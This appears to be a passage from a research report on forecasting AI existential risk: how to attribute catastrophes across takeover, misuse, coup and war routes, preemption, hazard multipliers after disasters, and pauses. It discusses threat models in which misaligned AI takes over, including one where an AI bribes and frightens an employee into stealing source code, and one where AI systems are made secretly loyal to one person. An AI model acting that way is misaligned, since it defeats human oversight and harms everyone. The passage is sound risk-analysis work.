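Luo and colleagues' framework can be used to calculate how common joint attacks could be. Let x be the number of points in which either route alone would have sufficed. When the total is 11, takeover alone is responsible for 8 − x points and misuse alone for 5 − x, which leaves x − 2 points for catastrophes that need both, like the terrorist group's attack. None of these can be negative, so x lies between 2 and 5, and catastrophes that need both make up between 0 and 3 points. When the total is 16, they make up between 3 and 8.

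Luo and colleagues divide responsibility equally whenever both causes play an active part, whether both were necessary or either would have sufficed. In the example, this rule gives the same 7 and 4 as the Shapley value for every possible x, so dividing the total doesn't require knowing how many catastrophes need both routes. The result holds only if opening a route never prevents a catastrophe. Forestalling breaks that condition, because a small misuse disaster might provoke a response that stops a later takeover.

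One can give joint catastrophes a class of their own instead of dividing them between routes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this for diseases with "causal pie weights", which give each class of sufficient causes its own share and sum to exactly 100%. The terrorist attack would then belong to a class called "takeover and misuse together", and neither specialist would have to give it up. But the number of classes grows quickly with the number of routes. Four routes have 11 possible combinations, in addition to the four single-route classes.

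### Where published taxonomies draw the line

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify futures in which AI leads to the deaths of all or almost all humans. If nobody intended to kill, the event is unintentional. Otherwise it belongs to one of four classes, depending on whether states, institutions, individuals or AI itself intended to kill. A scenario can fit several classes, so Critch and Tsimerman suggest assigning it to the first one that fits, in that order.

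The terrorist attack therefore belongs in the class for individuals. The class for AI comes last and covers only events "without the involvement of any human intention to commit omnicide". The classification would be the same if the system had planned everything and the terrorists had meant to destroy only one city, because Critch and Tsimerman borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which an intent to kill some people makes all the resulting deaths intentional. But human help alone doesn't move an event out of the AI class. In their AI scenario, a system bribes and frightens an employee into stealing another system's source code, but the employee doesn't want anyone to die.

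Their rule avoids double counting, but it attributes every joint case involving a murderous human to the humans. The probability for the AI class could therefore be small even if misaligned systems contribute substantially to the danger. The rule also leaves out takeovers in which people survive but lose control over their future, which count as existential catastrophes in this report.

Other taxonomies have no tie-breaking rule. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes misalignment as harm that arises despite good human intentions. The terrorists had bad intentions, so the attack looks like misuse. But the paper's test of main responsibility is hard to apply when both contributions were necessary.

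Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps the steps from hazard to harm for six risks and describes each along seven dimensions, including whether the source is humans, AI or a combination. Chin lists humans as the source of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and AI as the source of sudden loss of control. But in Chin's example of sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons. Biological weapons therefore appear on both pathways, and none of the six risks has the "combination" label that would fit an attack caused by humans and AI together. Chin acknowledges that real risks are interconnected and assigns no probabilities, so the overlap would lead to double counting only if someone else assigned probabilities to the pathways and added them.

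Sienicki and Sienicki are more explicit about the gap. They score autonomous misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition separately, then combine the four scores through a function they leave unspecified, partly because misuse may involve autonomous systems. This avoids adding up risks that may overlap, but forecasters still have to choose the function themselves.

Some catastrophes might have no main cause. Chin's six risks include a gradual loss of control, which no single agent or event brings about. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, which a superintelligent system causes suddenly, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. In the paper's accumulative scenario, set in 2040, years of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance,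 economic disruption and rights violations have left institutions fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments struggling with crises at home fail to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

A final-event rule would attribute this collapse to war, or to the cyberattack if the trigger counts as the final event. A first-event rule would require choosing among harms that developed side by side for years. The but-for test might assign full responsibility to every harm that was necessary for the blackout to cause collapse, or none to the cyberattack if another shock would soon have done the same damage. Shapley shares for the five harms could in principle be calculated, but this would require estimating the chance of collapse under 31 combinations of them. Kasirzadeh argues that no single AI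 application poses the existential threat. If a forecaster adds "accumulative collapse" to a list that already contains misuse and war, the entries for misuse and war must exclude the cyberattacks and conflicts that are part of such a collapse.

### Choosing a rule for forecasting, prioritising and blame

A forecast that adds up the probabilities of its routes needs classes that don't overlap, and readers must be able to tell which class a described future belongs to. A separate class for joint catastrophes meets both requirements if it is defined by who took part, for example "a misaligned system and people intending mass harm both made an essential contribution". If a list has no room for extra classes, a fixed order like Critch and Tsimerman's also works, provided the forecaster publishes it with the numbers. Shapley shares are less suitable because, although they sum correctly, they split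 a single catastrophe between routes and so cannot serve as probabilities of distinct events.

The but-for share is the relevant number for deciding what to prevent, because it measures how far the total risk would fall. In the first example, closing misuse lowers the total by 3 points, which is less than its Shapley share of 4 or its stand-alone risk of 5. In the example with harmful interaction, it lowers the total by 8 points, because it also stops the takeovers that need human accomplices. As Rothman and Greenland point out, blocking one component of a sufficient cause prevents the cases that depend on it, even if the other components remain unknown. But-for shares should not be added up for a programme that closes several routes. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, instead divide a total according to a chosen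 order. In the first example, closing misuse first lowers the total by 3 points, and then closing takeover lowers it by 8. If takeover is closed first, the reductions are 6 points for takeover and 5 for misuse.

Blame requires more than causation. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) treats intention and knowledge as further ingredients of moral responsibility, and warns that Shapley shares can assign more blame to whoever contributed more to a task. The terrorists meant to kill, and being unable to succeed alone hardly excuses them. A developer who released the system despite evidence that it was misaligned would also deserve blame, even though neither route in the calculation is called "negligence". Critch and Tsimerman's emphasis on intent is better suited to assigning blame than to prevention, but judging by intent alone would excuse the negligent developer.

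Courts don't always divide responsibility in proportion to causal contribution. Luo and colleagues discuss *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, a 2011 UK Supreme Court case about a claimant with mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. Asbestos at work had raised the risk by only about 18% above the risk from general background exposure, but the court assigned full responsibility to the workplace exposure because it had "materially increased the risk". *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value to apportion blame within a group, but also notes that if one guilty party cannot pay, the other may have to make full restitution. If terrorists and an AI system jointly carried out an attack that society survived, the terrorists might be dead or penniless and the AI system would have no money. Under such a rule, a negligent developer could then owe the whole sum, however small its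 causal share.

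## Counting routes that an earlier catastrophe closes off

Some catastrophes require two routes at once, but more often one would happen first and change the harm the other could still cause. Extinction closes off every later route, while other events may only delay a later route or leave it open.

| Earlier event | Later route | Effect on the later route |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, by any route | All others | Closed, because nobody is left |
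| Misaligned takeover | Misuse, seizure of power | Closed, because people have already lost control of their future |
| Lasting human dictatorship | Misaligned takeover | Closed, delayed or left open, depending on whether the ruler really controls the AI systems |
| War that destroys chip production | Takeover or misuse involving future AI systems | Delayed until somebody rebuilds the factories |
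| War that destroys chip production | Misuse of existing AI systems | Left open |

A takeover closes the misuse route even if people survive it. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that a takeover would kill a large fraction of humanity but probably not everyone. Survivors might still use AI to attack one another, which would add to the harm but not to the probability of an existential catastrophe, because humanity would already have lost control of its future.

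### Dictatorship and war

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 post by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could let a few people seize a country and keep it. Dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders or go on strike. A ruler who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need their cooperation, so his rule could be unusually stable. One commenter replied that such a ruler would also preempt a takeover by misaligned AI, by ending the AI race that causes most of the danger.

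Finnveden agreed that the remaining risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a coup. The race within the country would be over, and there would be new evidence that alignment was working, since AI systems capable of taking over a country had handed it to the person who instructed them. But he doubted that coups would prevent many takeovers. A coup leader has to trust AI systems with the job and can't easily have people watch them, because most people oppose his plan, so misaligned systems would have an excellent opportunity to keep power for themselves. Successful coups would therefore tend to happen in futures where alignment had gone well and takeover was unlikely anyway.

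Another participant doubted that the risk would fall so far, because the international race would continue and misaligned systems that had used a human to seize one country might keep using him for a while. Finnveden answered that a country with a large lead could soon end the international race too, but he conceded that this argument fails if the race is close. A successful coup might also be a bad sign for alignment, because a country that neglected its defences against coups may also have neglected those against AI systems.

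The dispute affects how much preemption reduces the sum. Suppose lasting dictatorship has a net probability of 6% and takeover 10%. If they are independent, the overlap is 0.6 percentage points. If takeover would otherwise have happened in 2% of the futures with a dictatorship, the overlap is 0.12 points, and adding the two probabilities is almost correct. If it would have happened in 30% of them, the overlap is 1.8 points. But many of those futures contain misaligned AI systems, so the dictator may not stay in power for long.

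A state might also start a war to stop a rival's AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war as a separate route. If a state believes AGI would let its rival dominate everyone else, it has a reason to attack first. They think sabotage or a missile strike could halt work at a data centre almost at once. Destroying chip factories would take longer to have an effect, because installed chips would keep running, but the resulting shortage could last for years.

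If humanity survives such a war, the knowledge of how to build the systems probably survives too, and work can resume, though it might do so under worse conditions. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that war between major powers could make coordination on AI much harder and increase technological competition.

### How order and time horizon change the shares

Suppose that catastrophic misuse and misaligned takeover are independent risks. Misuse has a hazard of 2.5% a year for ten years, after which vaccines and screening end the danger. Takeover has no hazard during those ten years, because AI systems are not yet capable enough, and a hazard of 2.5% a year from then on.

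| Period | Crude, misuse | Crude, takeover | Total | Sum of net probabilities | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 22.1% | 0% | 22.1% | 22.1% | 0 points |
| 20 years | 22.1% | 17.2% | 39.3% | 44.2% | 4.9 points |
| 30 years | 22.1% | 30.6% | 52.8% | 61.5% | 8.7 points |

Over 20 years, each route has a net probability of 22.1%. But takeover can happen only in the 77.9% of futures without a misuse catastrophe in the first decade, so its crude probability is 17.2%. If takeover came first and misuse second, their crude probabilities would swap and the total would still be 39.3%. If both hazards were 1.25% a year for the whole 20 years, each route would have a crude probability of 19.7%. A route can therefore account for a larger share of the total just because its danger peaks early.

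The overlap grows with the horizon, as it does with constant hazards, but here the end date also affects which route looks worse. Misuse accounts for all the risk over 10 years, 56% over 20 and 42% over 30.

A delay can look like prevention for the same reason. If a war postponed the start of the takeover hazard by five years, the net probability of takeover over the 20-year period would fall from 22.1% to 11.8%. Over 25 years, it would be 22.1% again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give another reason to look beyond the first AGI, which is that the risks are "not one-shot". The first system might be safe and a more powerful successor misaligned, or society might prevent misuse for years and then fail when institutions or technologies change.

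### Preemption does not protect anyone

Reducing the 20-year estimate from 44.2% to 39.3% corrects the double counting, but the futures in the overlap are still lost.

Preemption changes the expected loss only if some outcomes are worse than others. Let bₖ be the fraction of the future's value that a catastrophe by route k destroys. The expected loss is the sum of each route's crude probability times its bₖ. Suppose misuse causes extinction, which destroys everything, while takeover leaves people alive but powerless and destroys 60%. The expected loss over 20 years is 22.1 + 0.6 × 17.2, or 32.5% of the future's value. With takeover first and misuse second, it is 30.5%, although the probability of catastrophe is the same. Sienicki and Sienicki combine three existential endpoints into one event, which avoids counting a future twice, but the probability of that event doesn't reflect this difference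 in expected loss.

The commenter on *AI-enabled coups* applied similar reasoning to dictatorship. If a human takeover destroys 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover destroys all of it, a coup that prevents an AI takeover could be a great improvement. On these figures, coups reduce the expected loss if more than 10% of the futures with a successful coup would otherwise have ended in an AI takeover. A forecaster can't simply compare their overall estimate of AI takeover risk with this threshold, because Finnveden's argument implies that the risk is lower in the futures where coups succeed. The 10% threshold also applies only if the coup permanently prevents an AI takeover. If AI systems still had a 20% chance of deposing the dictator and destroying the rest of the future's value, the expected loss after a coup would be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100% = 28%, and the threshold would rise to 28%.

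It is also unclear whether human takeover would be milder than AI takeover. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which Forethought labels a rough research note, leans toward the view that it would be worse. The note argues that developers train AI systems to be honest and kind, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty. It adds that humans can be vengeful or sadistic, and that anyone willing to seize the world is probably worse than the average person. But it acknowledges that an AI takeover would suggest that alignment had failed, and that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity. If human takeover is the worse outcome, a coup that preempts an AI takeover increases the expected loss.

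### When aligned AI closes the other routes

A successful transition to advanced AI could also close off later routes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* explains this using Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as humanity remains in a vulnerable condition, as with nuclear war or asteroid strikes. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from a single change, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. If that AI is aligned, it might be able to eliminate the state risks.

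Suppose the hazard of catastrophic misuse is 0.2% a year for a century, which gives a net probability of 18.1%. Suppose also that superintelligence arrives after 20 years, with a 10% chance of an immediate takeover. The two probabilities sum to 28.1%, and treating them as independent gives 26.3%. But if an aligned superintelligence ends misuse, humanity faces that hazard for only 20 years. Misuse then has a crude probability of 3.9% and takeover 9.6%, for a total of 13.5%. The drop from 28.1% to 26.3% comes from preemption and saves nobody. The further drop to 13.5% consists of futures in which humanity escapes both catastrophes.

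This calculation assumes a lot about what alignment would achieve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks from AI and argue that technical alignment by itself eliminates only one of them, misaligned takeover. It would leave misuse of aligned AGI, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns and the gradual transfer of power to AI. Aligned systems might help with all four, but only if the people who control them use them that way.

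The benefit also depends on when the transition happens. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) treats the date of deployment as a choice. Suppose the background hazard is a constant d per year, and the chance x that deployment causes extinction falls exponentially at a rate r as safety research advances. Deploying at time t succeeds with probability

e^(−dt) × (1 − x(t)).

Let x be the deployment risk, r the yearly rate at which it falls, and d the yearly background hazard. Waiting a little longer lowers the chance of survival at a rate of d(1 − x) because of the background hazard, and raises it at a rate of rx because deployment becomes safer. Both rates are multiplied by the chance of having survived so far. The two effects balance when x = d/(d + r). If the background hazard is 0.1% a year and deployment risk falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait until deployment risk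 is about 1%.

An actor concerned with its own survival may deploy sooner. Under the same formula, a government that estimates its own chance of destruction at 1% a year would accept a deployment risk of about 9%. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase existential risk, by making deployment safe enough for a selfish actor before it is safe enough for humanity.

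*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* also favours delay in most cases. Its guess is that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers the chance by about one percentage point. Using Ord's figures, it puts the combined state risks at only about 0.003% a year. The main argument against waiting is the danger from other new technologies, especially engineered pathogens. Ord's figures put that danger at about 8% over the century. If it were spread evenly, it would be roughly 0.08 points a year, far less than the assumed gain from research. The conclusion depends heavily on the guess about research.

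In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He calculates that, in a choice between launching immediately and never launching, people alive today would gain life expectancy from a launch even if the chance of annihilation were almost 97%, assuming that success would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. The 97% figure does not represent an acceptable level of existential risk for humanity as a whole, because he counts only the interests of existing people, and ageing is the main danger they face.

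Speed affects state risks and transition risks differently. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, find that if a risky technology already exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises existential risk is typically positive. Faster growth brings safety technologies sooner and makes society more willing to pay for them. The 2024 version of the paper adds that faster growth shortens the time spent at each level of technology. But in a passage of the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that merely running a dangerous experiment sooner doesn't change its cumulative risk, and that haste can increase it. Likewise, a war that only postpones superintelligence leaves the transition risk unchanged while state risks continue to accumulate. The war lowers the transition risk only if the survivors use the time to make AI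 safer.

### When measures against misuse increase other risks

A government that fears misuse by its rivals, and trusts itself with AI, has a reason to build AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find this reasoning in statements by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who argue that democracies need to develop AGI before authoritarian states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing encourages the rivals to race too, and that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability. In the 20-year example, a race that halved the hazard of misuse but made the takeover hazard start five years earlier would leave the total at 39.3%.

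Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, the form of release most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse, because anyone can then remove the safeguards. But restricting access creates a different problem, as *AI-enabled coups* warns that exclusive access to the best systems could help a small group seize power. In its fictional example, the US government puts all frontier development into one project for national security, and the project's director makes the military's AI systems secretly loyal to himself. A commenter on the post adds that leaders who fear a coup may install their own allies to supervise AI laboratories, or speed up the race with China.

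*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* raises a similar objection to surveillance. It criticises Bostrom's argument that sufficiently dangerous technologies could justify mass surveillance and global control, because such measures would threaten political liberty. In the discussion of the essay, a reader replied that Bostrom himself considers the dangers to liberty. The author conceded that some of the wording was careless but still rejected Bostrom's narrower claim.

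Many measures avoid the trade-off. *AI-enabled coups* recommends alignment audits, monitoring of AI activity, transparency about capabilities and security against tampering, all of which would also help prevent a misaligned takeover. Finnveden expects measures to differ greatly in their effect on takeover risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that partial alignment might leave a system capable of takeover but also make it obedient enough for someone to use in a single catastrophic attack. They list possible ways to avoid the trade-off, including giving AI systems goals with strict limits in time and scope, and aligning them with the interests of everyone their actions could affect.

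## Modelling a smaller disaster that changes later risk

After a disaster that humanity survives, later routes to catastrophe remain possible, but the disaster may change how dangerous they are. The hazard multiplier is the factor by which the disaster changes a later hazard. A multiplier of 0.5 halves the hazard, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. Medical statisticians call a similar quantity a hazard ratio, and they have a standard model for nonfatal events that change a patient's later risk of death.

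### The illness-death model

The illness-death model has three states: healthy, ill and dead. A healthy person can fall ill or die, and an ill person can die. Each of these three moves has its own hazard. *Marginal Structural Illness-Death Models for Semi-Competing Risks Data* (2022) credits the model to the statisticians Evelyn Fix and Jerzy Neyman. In a typical use, *Prediction of long-term outcomes of HIV-infected patients developing non-AIDS events* estimates how a serious illness unrelated to AIDS changes HIV patients' later outcomes.

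For AI risk, the three states become "no disaster yet", "after a sub-existential disaster" and "existential catastrophe". Ismam (2023), in *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, suggests a similar adaptation in which "elevated states" replace illness. For instance, a world 3°C warmer might be more prone to nuclear war. Unlike illness, which usually makes death more likely, a disaster could make a later catastrophe less likely. One reader of Ismam's post suggested that a pandemic might increase biological risk while reducing the risk of some conflicts. An estimate with several routes may therefore need a different multiplier for each.

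Suppose that misaligned takeover is the only existential route. Let h be its yearly hazard before any disaster, d the yearly hazard of a sub-existential disaster, and m the hazard multiplier, so that the takeover hazard after a disaster is mh. The probability of reaching time t without a takeover is

S(t) = e^(−(h+d)t) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(h+d)u) × d × e^(−mh(t−u)) du.

The first term is the chance that neither a disaster nor a takeover happens by time t. The integral covers the futures in which a disaster happens at some time u and humanity still avoids takeover until t. Inside it, e^(−(h+d)u) is the chance of reaching u with neither event, d is the hazard of the disaster at that moment, and e^(−mh(t−u)) is the chance of avoiding takeover for the remaining t − u years at the changed hazard. If the hazards are constant and h + d differs from mh, the formula simplifies to

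S(t) = e^(−(h+d)t) + [d / (h + d − mh)] × [e^(−mht) − e^(−(h+d)t)].

### Halving or doubling the later hazard

Suppose, using invented figures, that the takeover hazard is 2% a year and the disaster hazard is 5% a year over a 20-year period.

| | Disaster has no effect | Disaster halves the hazard | Disaster doubles the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover before any disaster | 21.5% | 21.5% | 21.5% |
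| Takeover after a disaster | 11.4% | 6.1% | 20.0% |
| Total risk of takeover | 33.0% | 27.7% | 41.6% |

The columns don't add up exactly because of rounding. If the disaster has no effect, the total is the same 33.0% that a takeover hazard of 2% a year gives by itself. If the disaster halves the hazard, the total falls by only about five percentage points, because many takeovers happen before any disaster and others happen afterwards despite the lower hazard. Even a disaster that made takeover impossible from then on would leave a risk of 21.5%.

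The break-even multiplier is 1, whatever the disaster hazard, but forecasters rarely know whether the multiplier is above or below 1. If halving and doubling are equally likely, the expected risk is the average of 27.7% and 41.6%, or 34.6%. This is higher than if the disaster had no effect, because doubling adds two percentage points to the yearly hazard while halving removes only one. The disaster lowers the expected risk only if the chance that it halves the hazard exceeds 62%.

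The expected risk rises to 34.6% because the multiplier averages 1.25, not because the effect is uncertain. If the later hazard were equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the multiplier would average 1 and the expected risk would be 32.6%. This is slightly less than with no effect, because each additional point of hazard adds a little less to the total risk. A forecaster who thinks a disaster "could go either way" should therefore write down the two possible hazards before concluding that the effects cancel.

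The multiplier could be 1 or more even if a disaster frightens everybody. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a catastrophe that would harm all competitors equally, whoever caused it. The harm therefore cancels out when each competitor compares deploying first with waiting, no matter how large they think it would be.

The size of the effect also depends on how common such disasters are. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) put the chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years at 10%, with individual estimates from 1% to 40%. This is a hazard of about 1% a year. At that rate, if such a disaster would halve the takeover hazard, the 20-year takeover risk falls from 33.0% to 31.6%, and if it would double the hazard, the risk rises to 35.2%.

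A hazard of 5% a year fits a looser definition of disaster. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic. Their definition included losses above $100 billion, even without deaths. Smaller disasters will happen more often but are less likely to provoke a response strong enough to halve later risk.

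Estimating the multiplier requires comparing the same world with and without the disaster. Suppose half of all possible futures have careless AI developers, with a disaster hazard of 8% a year and a takeover hazard of 3%. In the other half, developers are careful and the hazards are 2% and 1%. The averages are again 5% and 2%. But four fifths of early disasters happen in the careless futures, so the average takeover hazard just after an early disaster is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 1% = 2.6%. The disaster seems to have raised the takeover hazard by 30%, even though it had no effect on that hazard in either group of futures. The same problem arises in medicine when frail patients are more likely both to fall ill and to die, and some versions of the illness-death model include a "shared frailty" term to allow for it.

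### A response that wears off

In the formula above, a disaster changes the takeover hazard permanently, but political responses often don't last. Governments may relax rules once the memory of the disaster fades, and developers may then hurry to make up for lost time. Suppose the takeover hazard is 2% a year before the disaster, falls to 1% a year for the next five years, and then changes again.

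| Effect of the disaster on the takeover hazard | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 33.0% |
| Halves it permanently | 16.3% | 27.7% |
| Halves it for five years, then returns it to 2% | 16.8% | 31.0% |
| Halves it for five years, then raises it to 3% | 17.3% | 33.9% |
| Halves it for five years, then raises it to 4% | 17.8% | 36.6% |

In the last two rows, the disaster lowers the risk over 10 years but raises it over 20. Someone who assessed only the first 10 years would wrongly conclude that the disaster was protective.

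The break-even point for a single disaster follows from adding up the hazard in the years that remain. Let the response last L years with multiplier m₁, and let the multiplier afterwards be m₂, which is greater than 1. If s years remain after the disaster and s is longer than L, the disaster makes no difference when

m₁L + m₂(s − L) = s, which gives s = L(m₂ − m₁)/(m₂ − 1).

If a disaster halves the hazard for five years and doubles it afterwards, the break-even point s is 7.5 years, because two and a half years at the doubled hazard cancel the reduction from the first five. A disaster less than 7.5 years before the end of the period therefore lowers the risk, and an earlier one raises it. If the later hazard is one and a half times the original, s is 10 years.

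A forecaster doesn't know when the disaster will happen, so they must average over its possible dates to find the overall break-even point. Over 20 years, halving the hazard for five years lowers the total risk only if the later hazard stays below about 1.33 times the original, or 2.7% a year. If the hazard eventually rises to twice the original, the protection has to last about nine years to lower the total risk.

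Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a reason a pause might be short. His model has two rival countries that agree to stop advancing frontier AI while their computing power continues to double every six months. The trailing country would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement at the start, but less than six if it did so after two years. The other side therefore has less time to react as the pause goes on, so deterring a secret breakout requires more monitoring. In Gan's example, voluntary cooperation can last 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation isn't possible even at the start.

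These results come from an illustrative scenario, but they suggest that five years of protection is optimistic. With the hazards used above, a response that halved the takeover hazard for two years and then lapsed would lower the 20-year risk only from 33.0% to 32.1%.

Growing computing power could also make the hazard higher after a pause than before it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI takes 18 months at full speed to progress from automating the engineering work of AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. Gan's equations imply that after a two-year pause at the start, the same progress would take about six and a half months. Gan notes that a pause removes the danger of training stronger models only while it lasts. The postponed danger would then be concentrated in fewer months.

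Safety research during the pause could offset this. In Gan's calibration, a year of this research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two thirds, but he acknowledges that nobody has measured how productive such research is. Developers also don't have to restart at full speed. After a one-year delay, a laboratory could follow its original schedule while using only an eighth of its computing power for capability research, instead of half, and much of the rest for safety. Whether a pause lowers later risk therefore depends heavily on the rules for ending it.

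Temporary responses also violate the common memoryless assumption that the hazard depends only on the current state and not on how long it has lasted. *Assessing and relaxing the Markov assumption in the illness-death model* (2021) covers medical cases where this assumption fails because the time since the illness began matters. Ismam knows that it fails for patients who have been ill for a long time, but expects the effects of memory on existential risk to be "very minor". They are not minor here, since the 20-year risk ranges from 27.7% to 36.6% depending on what happens after the fifth year. Adding a fourth state, "after the response has lapsed", would capture most of the difference.

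### A disaster that might be final

A disaster that could serve as a warning might instead be existential. A pathogen designed with AI might kill a million people and lead to strict controls, or it might spread further and kill everyone. Let q be the probability that a disaster is existential. Only a fraction 1 − q of disasters lead to the state in which humanity can respond, so the integral in the survival formula is multiplied by 1 − q.

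If disasters that humanity survives permanently halve the takeover hazard, the total existential risk over 20 years is 30.0% when q is 5%, 32.4% when q is 10% and 37.2% when q is 20%, compared with 33.0% in a world with no such disasters.

For a single disaster with s years remaining, the break-even point is where the chance of surviving both the disaster and the reduced hazard equals the chance of surviving the original hazard:

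(1 − q)e^(−mhs) = e^(−hs), which gives q = 1 − e^(−(1−m)hs).

If a disaster halves the hazard of a later takeover, the break-even value of q is 18.1% with 20 years remaining, 9.5% with 10 and 4.9% with five. An earlier disaster can carry more risk and still lower the total because its protection lasts longer. Averaged over possible disaster dates in a 20-year period, the break-even value is 11.1%. Even if disasters made a later takeover impossible, the average would be only 21.3%.

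The two complications both lower the break-even value of q. If the halving lasts five years and the hazard then returns to its original level, the break-even value falls from 11.1% to 4.5%. Disasters may also recur, as in *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, which allows for several collapses of civilisation. If disasters continue at 5% a year and only the first brings protection, the break-even value is 7.2% even with a permanent halving.

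Forecasts for very large disasters lie at or above these thresholds. In a 2022 forecasting tournament described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate short-term predictions, gave 9% and 1%. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median crudely suggests that about 30% of catastrophes would be extinctions in the experts' view and 11% in the superforecasters'. These figures cover all causes, not only AI, and the tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed at least a tenth of humanity. A cyberattack that causes a week of blackouts would have a far lower q, though perhaps also a weaker effect on policy.

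### When one failure isolates another

Reliability engineers have studied a mechanical version of forestalling. In some systems, the failure of one part disconnects others, and faults in the disconnected parts can no longer spread. The disconnection contains a fault only if it happens first, because otherwise the fault has already spread. *Reliability Analysis of Probabilistic Competing Failure Systems* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) builds on work by Liudong Xing and Gregory Levitin on this competition between isolation and propagation.

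Their example is a home security system in which two outdoor sensors send signals through a relay. A jamming attack through either sensor can bring down the whole system. Each sensor has a jamming hazard of 0.00005 an hour, so the two together have 0.0001, and the relay also fails at a rate of 0.0001 an hour. Consider jamming alone over 1,000 hours. If a broken relay had no effect on the attacks, the chance of a system-wide crash would be 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.52%. If a broken relay always isolated both sensors, an attack would have to come before the relay failed, and the chance would be

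[0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.0001)] × (1 − e^(−0.2)) = 9.06%.

This is the illness-death model with a multiplier of zero. Relay failure corresponds to the smaller disaster, and a system-wide crash corresponds to the existential catastrophe. Isolation prevents a crash in fewer than one in 200 missions, because the relay seldom fails and an attack seldom follows a failure.

In Wang and colleagues' example, a broken relay may not isolate a sensor. A sensor with enough battery power can bypass the relay, reach the control system directly and still spread a fault. One sensor has a 10% chance of being isolated and the other 90%. The multiplier is therefore 0, 0.5 or 1, with an average of 0.5, and the chance of a crash from jamming is 9.29%.

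Relay failure also does harm because the homeowner loses any sensor it isolates. When Wang and colleagues include ordinary breakdowns and more limited attacks, the whole system fails in 14.8% of missions. Their figures imply a failure rate of 15.1% when the relay works throughout and 12.1% when it breaks. Losing the relay makes the system less likely to fail here because an indoor sensor and a smart bracelet provide backup, so losing the isolated sensors does less harm than the attacks they would have spread.

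An AI disaster might reduce later risk if it led governments to disconnect data centres through which a misaligned system could later have spread. Disconnection would stop only systems that depended on those data centres. If people had already copied a model to machines elsewhere, it could keep running.

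## How earlier technologies fared after disasters

Nobody knows the hazard multiplier for a major AI disaster, so forecasters often reason from other dangerous technologies. The usual example is nuclear power, which has a mixed history, although many people believe it collapsed because of its accidents. Virus research, airliners and pandemic prevention also have mixed histories.

### How a disaster becomes policy

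Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a public problem. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a survey of the subject, traces the idea to the work of John Kingdon. He held that policy changes when people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal and politicians are willing to act, all at the same time. A disaster can make people notice the problem and politicians want to act, but someone still has to develop a workable proposal.

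After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, all three conditions held. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, so bills were ready when the tanker ran aground in March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compares oil spills with earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents, and concludes that different types of disaster lead to different kinds of politics.

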